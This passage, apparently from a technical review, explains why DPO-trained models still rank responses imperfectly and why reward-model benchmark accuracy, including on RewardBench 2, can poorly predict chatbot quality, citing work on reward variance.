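Even perfect training would leave some rankings wrong, because the DPO objective is designed to balance people's choices against the reference model. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, the ideal DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds in favor of that response by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), which is about 4,800 when β is 0.1. In the first example, the rejected response would still be 4.6 times as probable as the preferred one. But this accounts for only part of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with perfect training, the four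 models could typically have scored 19 to 59 percentage points higher than they did.

A chatbot can be good even if its ranking accuracy is low. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the chatbot's win rate rose together. Later, as the model moved away from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the gaps too much damages the general writing ability the model had before. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy matters more when developers use the model's own probabilities to judge other responses.

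Later methods have taken two approaches. *FocalPO* (2025) concentrates training on pairs the model already ranks correctly, on the premise that DPO can't repair the wrong ones. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tries to improve the ranking by training on whole lists of responses instead of pairs. Every list-based method in its tests raised the correlation between the model's ranking and the target ranking, but this didn't always produce a better chatbot. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PL-DPO, an existing method, won 68.9% of comparisons against its original version, while an 8-billion-parameter one won only 48.6%. The new method, in its best version, had the highest win rate on three of the four models tested.

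Chen and colleagues recommend starting from a better reference model and collecting new comparisons of the model's own responses during training. A theoretical result in Raheja and Pochhi's survey supports the second suggestion. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset, like DPO, need comparisons that cover the responses of every policy training might consider, while reinforcement learning, which generates responses during training, needs comparisons that cover only the best policy's responses.

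### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of held-out comparisons, but that accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the resulting chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models' scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, with the quality of the chatbots they were used to train. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse chatbots.

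Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better predictor with *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Most are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier test had used. In five of the six areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with two responses. The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

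Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The best in mid-2025, a scalar scorer with 8 billion parameters, reached 84.1%. Large language models acting as judges did a little worse overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, scored 79.5%. In mathematics, however, it scored 89.8% against the scalar scorer's 77.6%, so reasoning seems to help where a judge can check the answer by working it out. Newer judges may well do better, but the benchmark uses fixed responses, so even a high score wouldn't show that a judge stays accurate when a chatbot is trained to earn high scores from it.

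Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with results from best-of-n, which is similar to the benchmark's task. The scores were helpful but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could turn out much worse if its reward model came from a different family of language models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the reward model with the highest score.

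*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. In a simple version, each step raises a response's log-odds in proportion to how far its score exceeds the chatbot's current average. Suppose a reward model gives terrible responses −1 and decent ones scores between 0.90 and 0.91, all in the right order. It is perfectly accurate, but a chatbot that already writes only decent responses gets almost no signal from it. Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores over the responses the chatbot is likely to write, and prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to one over the cube root of this variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum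 time is ten times longer.

They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a chatbot faster than a perfect one. With 100 possible responses, a model could score the best response far above the other 99 and get every comparison among those 99 backwards. It would be right on only 99 of 4,950 pairs, or 2%, yet training would quickly make the best response more probable. This is an extreme case, and the proof assumes a chatbot with a separate adjustable number for every response. But experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters also found that a learned reward with higher variance sometimes trained a chatbot better than the true reward did.

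Reward variance depends on the chatbot as well as on the reward model, so the same reward model can work well for training one chatbot and poorly for another. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy has a similar problem, because benchmarks use other models' responses while training uses the chatbot's own. A developer can check both on a sample of the chatbot's current responses, by measuring how much the reward model's scores vary and comparing its preferences with people's judgments on some of the pairs. Training changes the chatbot's responses, so the developer has to repeat the check as training continues.
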